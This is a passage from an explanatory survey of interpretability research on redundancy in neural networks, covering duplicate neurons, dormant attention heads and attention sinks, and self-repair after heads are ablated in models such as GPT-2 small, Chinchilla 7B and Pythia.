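Neurons start with different random weights, so duplicates have to come from training. To study this, Martinelli and colleagues trained student networks to imitate the outputs of a teacher network. Students as narrow as the teacher got stuck at a high loss, while those four times as wide reliably came close to a perfect match.

A student network that matches the teacher network perfectly must contain each teacher neuron's incoming weights at least once, apart from changes of sign or scale. Its remaining neurons must be extra copies, or must cancel or combine in ways that leave the function unchanged. These surplus neurons help training reach a good solution, but have nothing new to compute once it does.

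Martinelli and colleagues used this to reconstruct the teacher by training several wide students and grouping neurons with similar incoming weights across them. Weights that appeared in every student belonged to the teacher, and weights that appeared in only one were surplus. The reconstructed layers had less than 10 percent more neurons than the originals. This is strong evidence about small networks that imitate a known network of the same kind. A language model has no narrow teacher to match exactly, so there is always some small remaining error that its surplus neurons can reduce.

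### The fewest neurons that compute the same function

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, defines the rank of a network's weights as the smallest number of hidden neurons that could compute exactly the same function on all inputs. His results are for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). That symmetry means neurons with exactly opposite incoming weights and biases can also merge. For example, the following network has five neurons:

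f(x) = 2 tanh(x) − 3 tanh(−x) + 1.5 tanh(2x + 1) − 1.5 tanh(2x + 1) + 4 tanh(0.5).

To find its rank:

1. Remove neurons with an incoming weight of zero. The fifth always contributes 4 tanh(0.5), or about 1.85, which can go into the output bias.
2. Merge neurons whose incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite. The first two become 5 tanh(x), and the next two get a combined outgoing weight of zero.
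3. Remove merged neurons with an outgoing weight of zero.

This leaves 5 tanh(x) + 1.85, so the rank is 1. A computer can do the same for very large layers because the work is little more than sorting the neurons. Theiss and colleagues found that some functions have several smallest networks that no reordering, sign change or rescaling of neurons can turn into one another.

Almost no network is compressible in this exact sense. Each condition requires some numbers to be exactly zero, equal or opposite, and random weights meet it with probability zero, just as a random point in a square almost never falls exactly on the diagonal. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so Farrugia-Roberts accepts that compressible settings may still matter in practice. A dead ReLU neuron only needs its sums to be below zero on the data, and a large region of possible weights satisfies that. This helps explain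 why researchers can find thousands of dead neurons but shouldn't expect thousands of perfect duplicates.

Near-duplicates are much more plausible than exact duplicates, and a network close to a compressible one computes a similar function. Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank reachable by changing each weight by at most a small amount ε. Deciding which neurons to group together is difficult. Suppose three neurons have equal biases and incoming weights of 1.00, 1.015 and 1.03, and ε is 0.02. All three can move to 1.015 and merge. But his fast approximate method compares each neuron with the first member of a group. If it starts with 1.00, it puts 1.03 in a separate group and reports two neurons instead of one.

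The approximate method can therefore overestimate the proximate rank but never underestimates it. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the network grows. This is a worst-case result, and good approximations may still be possible for real networks.

Some neurons can also be merged even though their weights are far apart. The functions tanh(100x) and tanh(200x) are almost identical except very close to zero, yet one incoming weight is twice the other. A high proximate rank therefore does not prove that a network needs all its neurons.

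### Neurons that can substitute for one another

Large language models also contain neurons that share a function without being copies of each other. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate which neurons most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than chance would predict, and divided the resulting network into communities. They then tested each community on new prompts by setting neurons to zero.

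One community of six neurons, in six different layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". Zeroing all six severely changed the prediction (median KL divergence 4.99). Shilov and colleagues also tried keeping these six, along with four neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and zeroing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers. The median divergence was then only 0.053.

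They then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts and kept all other MLP neurons in those layers, except the same four, at zero.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence from the original prediction |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
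| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest on its own, but removing it barely changes the model. An experimenter who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six mattered. A zero group leads to the opposite mistake, because deleting either of two cancelling neurons makes both look important.

Shilov and colleagues compare the arrangement to redundant voting. The votes are unequal, and whether a set of neurons is enough depends on the combination. For example, layers 5 and 12 together do better than layer 14 alone. The algebra for duplicates doesn't apply because the neurons sit in different layers and read different versions of the residual stream. Later neurons may also respond to the loss of earlier ones, as some neurons do when an attention head is missing, and this test can't distinguish such a response from redundancy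 that already existed.

Other communities have much less redundancy. In one that copies a word from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is indispensable to its community, although neurons outside the community might partly compensate for its removal in the full model.

The search also tends to miss the most redundant behaviours. Shilov and colleagues kept a community only if removing it changed the prediction, which would have excluded any community whose function the rest of the model could fully take over. The communities accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline, so these results don't show how common substitution is in the model as a whole.

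The "an" neurons also show why training might keep more components than a behaviour needs. With five of them present, the sixth changes the prediction very little, so the loss produces only a weak gradient to strengthen or remove it. Unlike a dead neuron, it still adds its output to the residual stream.

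## When do attention heads do nothing?

The idea that some attention heads in transformers go unused comes from work on machine translation. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in an English–French translation model and in BERT, an early language model. The translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. When removed one at a time, only eight of them significantly changed translation quality, and removing four of those eight improved it. When the researchers removed many heads at once, performance held up until they had removed about 20 percent of the translation model's heads or 40 percent of BERT's, then dropped sharply.

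In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used learned switches to choose which heads to remove from an English–Russian translation model. Removing 38 of its 48 encoder heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 points of BLEU, which rates similarity to human translations out of 100.

These results show that many heads were redundant, but not how many contributed nothing. Removing a head can be harmless because other heads do the same work or because a backup head takes over.

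### The attention sink

At each position in a text, a head gives a score sⱼ to every token so far. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of one vector per token, called the token's value vector vⱼ:

αⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ.

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can't give every token zero weight. If it gives them all the same very low score, softmax gives them equal weights. The head can still output almost nothing if it puts nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call a token that attracts this much attention an attention sink. In language models it is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to.

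Suppose a text has three tokens, and the second and third have value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). The table shows what a head outputs at the third token.

| Case | Scores | Weights | First token's value vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Head reads the second token | 0, 5, 0 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | (0, 0) | (1.97, 0.01) |
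| Head does nothing | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) |
| Same attention, larger first value | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (1, 1) | (1.00, 1.00) |

A variant called softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 1. With scores of −5 for all three tokens, each would get a weight of only 0.0066, and the head could output almost nothing without needing a sink. In a theoretical model of attention, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that when a head had no relevant token to find, softmax-1 reduced its attention to irrelevant ones.

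The last two rows of the table have identical attention weights but very different outputs. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call the first of these a "NOP", after the computer instruction for doing nothing, and the second a "broadcast", because every token that attends to the sink receives roughly the same vector. They prove that if a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a sink and its output is no longer than δ, then

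‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε),

where V is the length of the longest value vector. In the third row, ε is 0.013, δ is 0.019 and V is 2, so the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.046. A head that does nothing by means of a sink therefore needs a sink with almost no value.

Fesser and colleagues found both NOP-like and broadcast sinks in transformers that process images. Setting a sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the model's final representations of the image when the sink was NOP-like, but did change them when it was a broadcast sink. They did not run this test on language models. In those models, the first token receives no information from the text after it, so a fixed start marker could broadcast only a constant.

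### Why training produces sinks

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained a transformer with one head and one MLP on sequences drawn from a set of 64 characters. After most characters, the probabilities for the next one depended only on the current character. After the trigger characters "t", "e" and space, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The MLP learned the ordinary predictions and the head learned the copying. Zeroing the head made copying worse than random guessing but did not harm the ordinary predictions.

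On ordinary characters, the head attended to the first token. Guo and colleagues explain this by a feedback loop. Most tokens' value vectors have to stay large because the head uses them for copying, but adding them to the output anywhere else would make the prediction worse. Training therefore shifts attention to the token whose value vector does the least harm. The extra attention gives that vector more influence on the output, so training shrinks it, and attention then shifts further toward that token. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that the first token's score grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time if its value vector stays small and constant.

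Checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model showed a similar pattern. In one late layer, the sink tokens' share of attention rose quickly to between 90 and 100 percent and stayed there, while their value vectors shrank. OLMo has no special start marker, so the first token served as a sink whatever it was, as did full stops in the test sentence.

If this account is right, a head becomes dormant because the loss penalises its output in some contexts, so training can suppress unhelpful computation without deleting the component that performs it. A neuron, by contrast, can die by accident when a training step is too large, after which the loss no longer affects it.

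### Which heads are inactive?

Many researchers look for inactive heads by measuring how much attention goes to the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared this score with 11 others, including the size of the value vectors and the average size of the head's output. They tested 14 models on MMLU. For each question, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive, so the set could differ between questions. For some of the models, the table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

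| Model | First-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours the last column, because it shows the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen using the same test. But one score, the average size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, ranked first among all 12 scores for eight models and in the top three for 13 models. This makes sense, since a head with a small output adds little to the residual stream whatever its attention pattern.

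The scores also mark quite different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score to mark about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Apart from the layer-adjusted version of first-token attention, each of the other scores shared fewer than 19 percent of its marked heads with first-token attention. Random choices would share about 10 percent.

First-token attention can also depend heavily on the text. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the heads it marked as inactive were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they included more than half the heads in one early layer. To mark 15 percent of heads on MMLU, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 7.7 percent of a head's attention, which is too little to call a sink. The score based on output size marked similar shares of each layer on all three datasets tested.

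The share of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero more than doubled between OLMo-2-7B and its instruction-tuned version, but fell by about a third between the two Llama models. They still conclude that fine-tuning barely changes how heads behave, because the distributions of the heads' scores stay almost the same. Either the accuracy test is noisy or the rest of the model can come to depend more or less on a head without much change in the scores.

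*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* gives more support to first-token attention as a sign that a head does little. Its experiments removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured the effect on MMLU accuracy. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly ever mattered, while removing one with a low score had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. This pattern was less consistent in the early layers. In Gemma and Qwen, early heads had low sink scores but removing them made little difference, while in Llama some early layers had higher sink scores and removing their heads occasionally reduced accuracy.

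These findings are compatible, because a strong sink can be a good sign that one head is removable even though many inactive heads have no such sink. Removing heads one at a time is also a poor guide to the effect of removing them together. In the same experiments, pruning Qwen3-4B by 12.5 percent, starting with the strongest sinks, lowered its average score on multiple-choice tests only from 64.9 to 64.3 percent, but lowered its score on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning, from 86.1 to 31.7 percent. Gemma-3-12B's GSM8K score fell much less, from 71.5 to 66.7 percent. So, at least in Qwen, heads that looked like mere attention sinks on one kind of test were collectively important on another.

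### Heads that switch on and off

Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is active on computer code and dormant on ordinary prose. On GitHub samples, it attended to many different tokens, and zeroing it clearly raised the loss. On Wikipedia samples, it attended almost entirely to the first token, and zeroing it barely changed the loss. A researcher who tested only Wikipedia text would have classified this head as idle. Barbero and colleagues documented a more specialized head in Gemma 7B, which responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

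The 12 percent average from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues is the share of heads that were unnecessary for a particular question. Some of those heads may be necessary for another question, so the average isn't the share that a developer could permanently delete.

A head that is unnecessary throughout a large benchmark may still be useful elsewhere. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for heads they could remove from GPT-2 XL without raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only an on–off switch for each head. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads this way lowered perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16, whereas removing the same number at random raised it to 146.82.

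The researchers then tested whether the pruned model could still recite its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the full model continued with exactly the next 32 tokens for 5,540 passages, but the pruned model did so for only 473. The removed heads therefore contributed to recitation, which the perplexity test didn't measure. The improvement in perplexity may partly reflect specialisation, because the researchers trained the switches on the same kind of text they used for the test. When they trained the switches on a different benchmark, they got a different set of removable heads.

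The mathematics of softmax suggests how a network can keep a head that it rarely uses. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output o. Then

∂L/∂vⱼ = αⱼg

∂L/∂sⱼ = αⱼ g · (vⱼ − o).

In the three-token example, the dormant head gives the second token a weight of 0.007, so that token's value vector receives less than 1 percent of the gradient g. When the head attends to the second token, the same vector receives 98.7 percent. Text that leaves the head dormant therefore does little to change what the head does when active. But the gradient is not zero, and all inputs share the matrices that produce the scores and values, so many small updates could still add up. Weight decay also shrinks the head's weights.

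A network can thus keep a computation that affects the output only under a particular condition. These two heads don't show how rare that condition can be, because code and apostrophes are both common in training data. Even a dormant head still computes attention scores at every token, and those scores determine whether it becomes active.

### Are attention sinks necessary?

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studied a simple task that requires this kind of switching. Each sequence has a start marker and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start marker, and everywhere else it must output zero.

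For a model with one softmax attention layer, Ran-Milo proved that as the worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on the start marker must approach 1 at every position after it except the trigger. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output should be zero. To keep the error small, that token's value vector must be almost zero.
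2. At the trigger, the model uses the same value vectors to calculate the average. If they are almost zero for a range of different tokens, sequences with different averages produce nearly the same output.
3. The model therefore gets some of the averages wrong. To avoid this, the head has to put its weight on the start marker, whose value the average doesn't need.

If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights no longer have to add up to 1, and Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the start marker. In experiments, softmax models developed sinks but ReLU models did not. Guo and colleagues saw the same difference on their copying task. The sink therefore comes from softmax rather than the task. Gradient descent can't remove the requirement that attention weights add up to 1 by adjusting the model's parameters, just as it can't change the position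 of layer normalization.

In these tasks, the sink lets a head do useful work at one position without causing errors at the others, so it isn't waste. The result is weaker for deeper networks, where the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. One of Ran-Milo's trained models, with four layers of four heads each, had a head that put almost no attention on the start marker. The proof is about a synthetic task, so it can't establish that any particular dormant head in a language model is necessary.

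## What happens when an important attention head is removed?

Some attention heads contribute a lot to a model's output, yet removing them barely changes it, because other heads change what they do in response. Researchers call this self-repair when it happens within a single run, without retraining. They first described it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

### Mary, John and the name movers

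Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then mention John again as he hands something over. The text stops just before the recipient's name, so the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's preference by its margin, the score (or logit) for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

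They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the last token, other heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Also at the last token, name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to instead of raising it.

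Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The averaged outputs therefore still indicated that a name should come next, but not which one. The margin fell by only 5 percent.

When they searched the damaged model for heads that directly affected the margin, they found new ones. They selected eight that had an effect above 2 percent and no other role in the circuit, a selection they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like the main name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two attended mainly to "John". After the removal, the two opposing heads worked less strongly against the correct name, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it.

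A description of the circuit that leaves out the backups can therefore look accurate until someone removes heads from the model. To check for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model and compared the margins. The margins were fairly close when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a targeted search found sets of heads for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, so the circuit's 26 heads probably don't include every route to the answer.

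### Where the lost contribution went

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
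| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin, including other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation from attention heads. The other heads include the two that oppose the correct name, and part of the 1.17 probably comes from those two opposing it less.

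Removing the backups as well does much more damage than the separate effects would suggest.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when removed one at a time | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage, but removing both does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate effects added together. Even then, the margin is 1.27, about half its original size, so the model still has other ways to favour the correct name.

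The six neurons that make Llama choose a vowel sound after "an" showed a similar pattern, but that experiment couldn't distinguish existing redundancy from a response to damage. Gong and colleagues separated the two by removing the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. Compared with removing the name movers alone, this lowered the margin by a further 0.57, while removing the backups too would lower it by a further 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28). A little over half of the backups' contribution in the damaged model therefore came from changing their output, and the rest came from what they were already doing.

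The response also grows gradually. With all the name movers in place, removing one backup head lowered the margin by 0.046 on average. That drop grew to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 as the researchers removed one, two and three name movers. The effect of removing randomly chosen heads stayed below 0.02.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads also move names in the intact model when it processes more general text, so the name "backup" can be misleading if it suggests that they act only after a failure. Wang and colleagues similarly note that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts may look redundant on a narrow sample of what the model does. The backups are redundant, in the sense used here, on sentences about Mary and John, but deleting them could harm the model's performance on other text.

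### Separating a head's own effect from the repair

To measure self-repair, researchers need to know what would have happened if the rest of the model had not changed in response to the head's removal. They can work this out because the final residual stream vector is the sum of what every component wrote to it. If we hold the final normalization fixed, the score for the correct next token is also a sum, with one term for each component plus a constant. A head's term is called its direct effect (DE).

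If nothing after the head responded to its removal, the correct token's score would change by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE_head,

where Δlogit is the actual change in the correct token's score. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and replacing its output with one from an unrelated text reduces this to about zero. If the score falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up 60 percent of the loss. If the score fell by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3, which means that later components worked worse without the head.

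In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52 to the margin disappeared, but the margin fell by only 0.28, so the same subtraction gives a repair of about 2.24, or 89 percent of the lost contribution.

The formula includes any later change that offsets the loss, whether another head takes over or an opposing component becomes weaker. It covers only a head's direct effect on the prediction of the next token. A head that mainly supplies information to later heads may have a direct effect near zero, and removing it can do serious damage that counts as negative self-repair under the formula.

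### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. They used Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 prompts that required it to recall a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 different replacement prompts. They measured how much the score of the model's preferred answer changed.

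McGrath and colleagues expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect on the answer, because later layers might depend on it too. For most prompts and layers, it did less damage. In one example, when they removed the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

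Some later MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and after the removal they lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost score in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest. The balance between them changed with depth. When the researchers removed the attention in layer 23, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs, so the comparison to new heads growing back doesn't fit that layer very well.

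At layer 23, the direct effect of the removed layer explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation, so the compensation there was highly predictable. But the repair was only partial in every layer after the thirteenth, where the compensation rose by less than one unit for each unit of direct effect lost. Removing early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect, which suggests that the rest of the model could not easily replace the information they supplied.

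Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups in GPT-2 came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B also self-repairs, and its developers trained it without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say they disprove the guess, but dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

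Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and averaged the results over a million tokens of its training text. This is a broader test than prompts about names or facts, and a less drastic intervention than removing a whole layer. For many heads, the score of the correct token fell by less than the head's direct effect, so the model partly compensated for losing the head's original output.

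Self-repair happened even for heads in the last layer. In Pythia-1B, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so there is no later head or MLP that could respond to the removal of these heads. Only the final normalization comes after them, so it must cause the repair.

Rushing and Nanda also tested models from other families, including GPT-2 and Llama. For each head, they looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, because most heads matter on only a few tokens. Many heads in later layers again showed self-repair, but the amount varied a lot. They mention informally that two common types of head did not seem to be repaired: those that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before.

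The repair also varied greatly from token to token for the same head. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so removing a head that had supported the right answer raised that answer's score. For some heads in Pythia-410M, a head's direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of removing that head.

It is hard to give a single figure for how much of a removed head's effect a model can repair. Dividing the repair by the direct effect gives extreme values when the direct effect is small. For example, a repair of 0.05 after losing a direct effect of 0.01 would count as 500 percent. The 89 percent for GPT-2's name movers and the 70 percent for Chinchilla describe particular components on particular tasks, and we shouldn't treat either as typical.

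### Why a dormant backup looks irrelevant

Self-repair can hide both the head that normally does the work and the head that replaces it. The second problem is worse if the backup does nothing at all until the main head fails. Gong and colleagues give a simple model of this case. Let m be 1 if the main head is present and 0 if it is missing, and let b be 1 or 0 in the same way for the backup. Together they contribute

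m + (1 − m)b

to the correct answer's score. A third head is active but has no connection to the answer.

| Heads removed | Contribution to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Backup only | 1 |
| Irrelevant head only | 1 |
| Main head only | 1 |
| Main head and irrelevant head | 1 |
| Main head and backup | 0 |

In the intact model, m = 1 and the term with b vanishes, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b, which is 1 − m, is zero. Removing the irrelevant head also has no effect, and its gradient is also zero. If the two heads are equally active, any method that scores heads by their activity, gradient and individual ablation in the intact model must give them the same score, because they differ only when the main head is missing.

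Conditional co-ablation uses this difference to find backups. The experimenter first chooses the main heads, then scores every other head as follows:

1. Remove the head from the intact model and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change.
2. Restore it, remove the main heads, and record the new scores as a baseline.
3. Remove the head as well and record the further change from that baseline.
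4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

If vᵢ is the change in token i's score and pᵢ is the token's probability in the intact model, the size of a change is

E(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ,

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the changes, weighted towards likely tokens. It ignores any shift that raises every score equally, since that would leave the probabilities unchanged. The subtraction in step 4 means that a head doesn't score highly merely because it always matters.

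### How well does the method find backups?

Gong and colleagues tested whether this score ranks the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small above the other 133 candidate heads. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | Main heads removed? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | No | 0.603 |
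| Best standard attribution method, based on gradients | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Compares both | 0.941 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 |

The last two rows show that real backups can be easy to find in an intact model. This doesn't contradict the proof, because both methods use information that the proof excludes: how a head's activity relates to that of other heads, and where the head attends. The documented backups also aren't fully dormant. The attention test, however, works only if the experimenter already knows what the backups should attend to.

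The AUC of 0.941 also makes the ranking seem more precise than it is. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups, and the top 20 contained about six. Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cutoff missed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and prevented the eight highest-ranked heads from responding, the margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they did the same with the eight documented backups.

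To check that the method wasn't just responding to damage, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, effect on the margin and overall change to the output. With these as the main heads, the average AUC was only about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The method also doesn't simply favour late layers, because it still reached an AUC of 0.909 when the only candidates were in the last three layers, where all the documented backups are.

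There is also some risk of circularity, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore defined a second set of five likely backups using only attention, copying behaviour and direct effects in the intact model. The method found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, though three of the five were also in the original eight.

The evidence from other models is much weaker, because no one has documented which of their heads are backups. Gong and colleagues took eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters and removed the four strongest induction heads from each, plus ten heads chosen by their method. In every model, this reduced performance on repeated sequences more than removing the same four plus ten random heads. But choosing the next ten strongest induction heads instead did more damage in three of the eight models, and the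 best gradient-based method from the GPT-2 comparison did slightly more damage on average. The test also can't distinguish backups from other heads that normally help with repeated sequences, since removing any ten of those would lower performance.

They tested for repair more directly in 12 experiments that removed different types of head. After each removal, they stopped one remaining head at a time from responding and measured how much performance fell. The method's scores correlated positively with these drops in 11 of the 12 experiments, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation works well on the circuit where researchers already knew the answer, but it is a poor guide to how much repair any one head provides elsewhere.

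## Why do trained networks compensate for damage?

Researchers have found compensation for damage in several families of language models, even though ordinary training never removes an attention head. A backup head that did nothing until another head was removed would never lower the training loss, so gradient descent would not favor it and weight decay would gradually shrink it. Either something else in training rewards compensation, or it is a by-product of components that exist for other reasons.

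### Rescaling by the final normalization

One by-product needs no backup at all. Before a model computes its next-token scores, it divides the final residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. A head that strongly supports the right answer tends to write in the same direction as other components, so removing it usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which magnifies everything that remains. For a head with no later components to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

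Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE_head.

Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Normalization has offset 38 percent of the expected drop, although no other component has changed its output. A 2 percent rescaling has this large an effect because it applies to the whole score, which is 20 times the head's direct effect.

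Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M and measured the scaling factor on the tokens where the head mattered most. The factor fell on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been supporting that token.

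They estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which would be a smaller amount whenever the repair is only partial. They offer the estimate as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

To test whether rescaling could explain the backups in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues repeated their experiment with every normalization factor frozen at its value in the intact model. The documented backups kept 81 percent of their growth in importance after the name movers were removed, while the average growth for other heads fell from about zero to below zero. So rescaling accounts for only about a fifth of the backups' growth on this task.

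Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report an even smaller share, at most 4.5 percent for the three neurons they checked. But they swapped activations between prompts instead of deleting them, which doesn't necessarily shorten the stream. They acknowledge that their figure doesn't apply to deletion.

### Components that push against the answer

Suppose an early component adds 1 to a word's score, and a later component reads that output and subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If we remove the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, so the score falls by only 0.3. By the formula for self-repair, the model has repaired 0.7, although the later component has only stopped subtracting. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

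Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two heads that oppose the correct name. According to Ahmad and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues had shown that this head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting, a behavior called copy suppression. Removing the name movers in layer 9 weakens the prediction of "Mary" before it reaches head 10.7, so the head has less to suppress.

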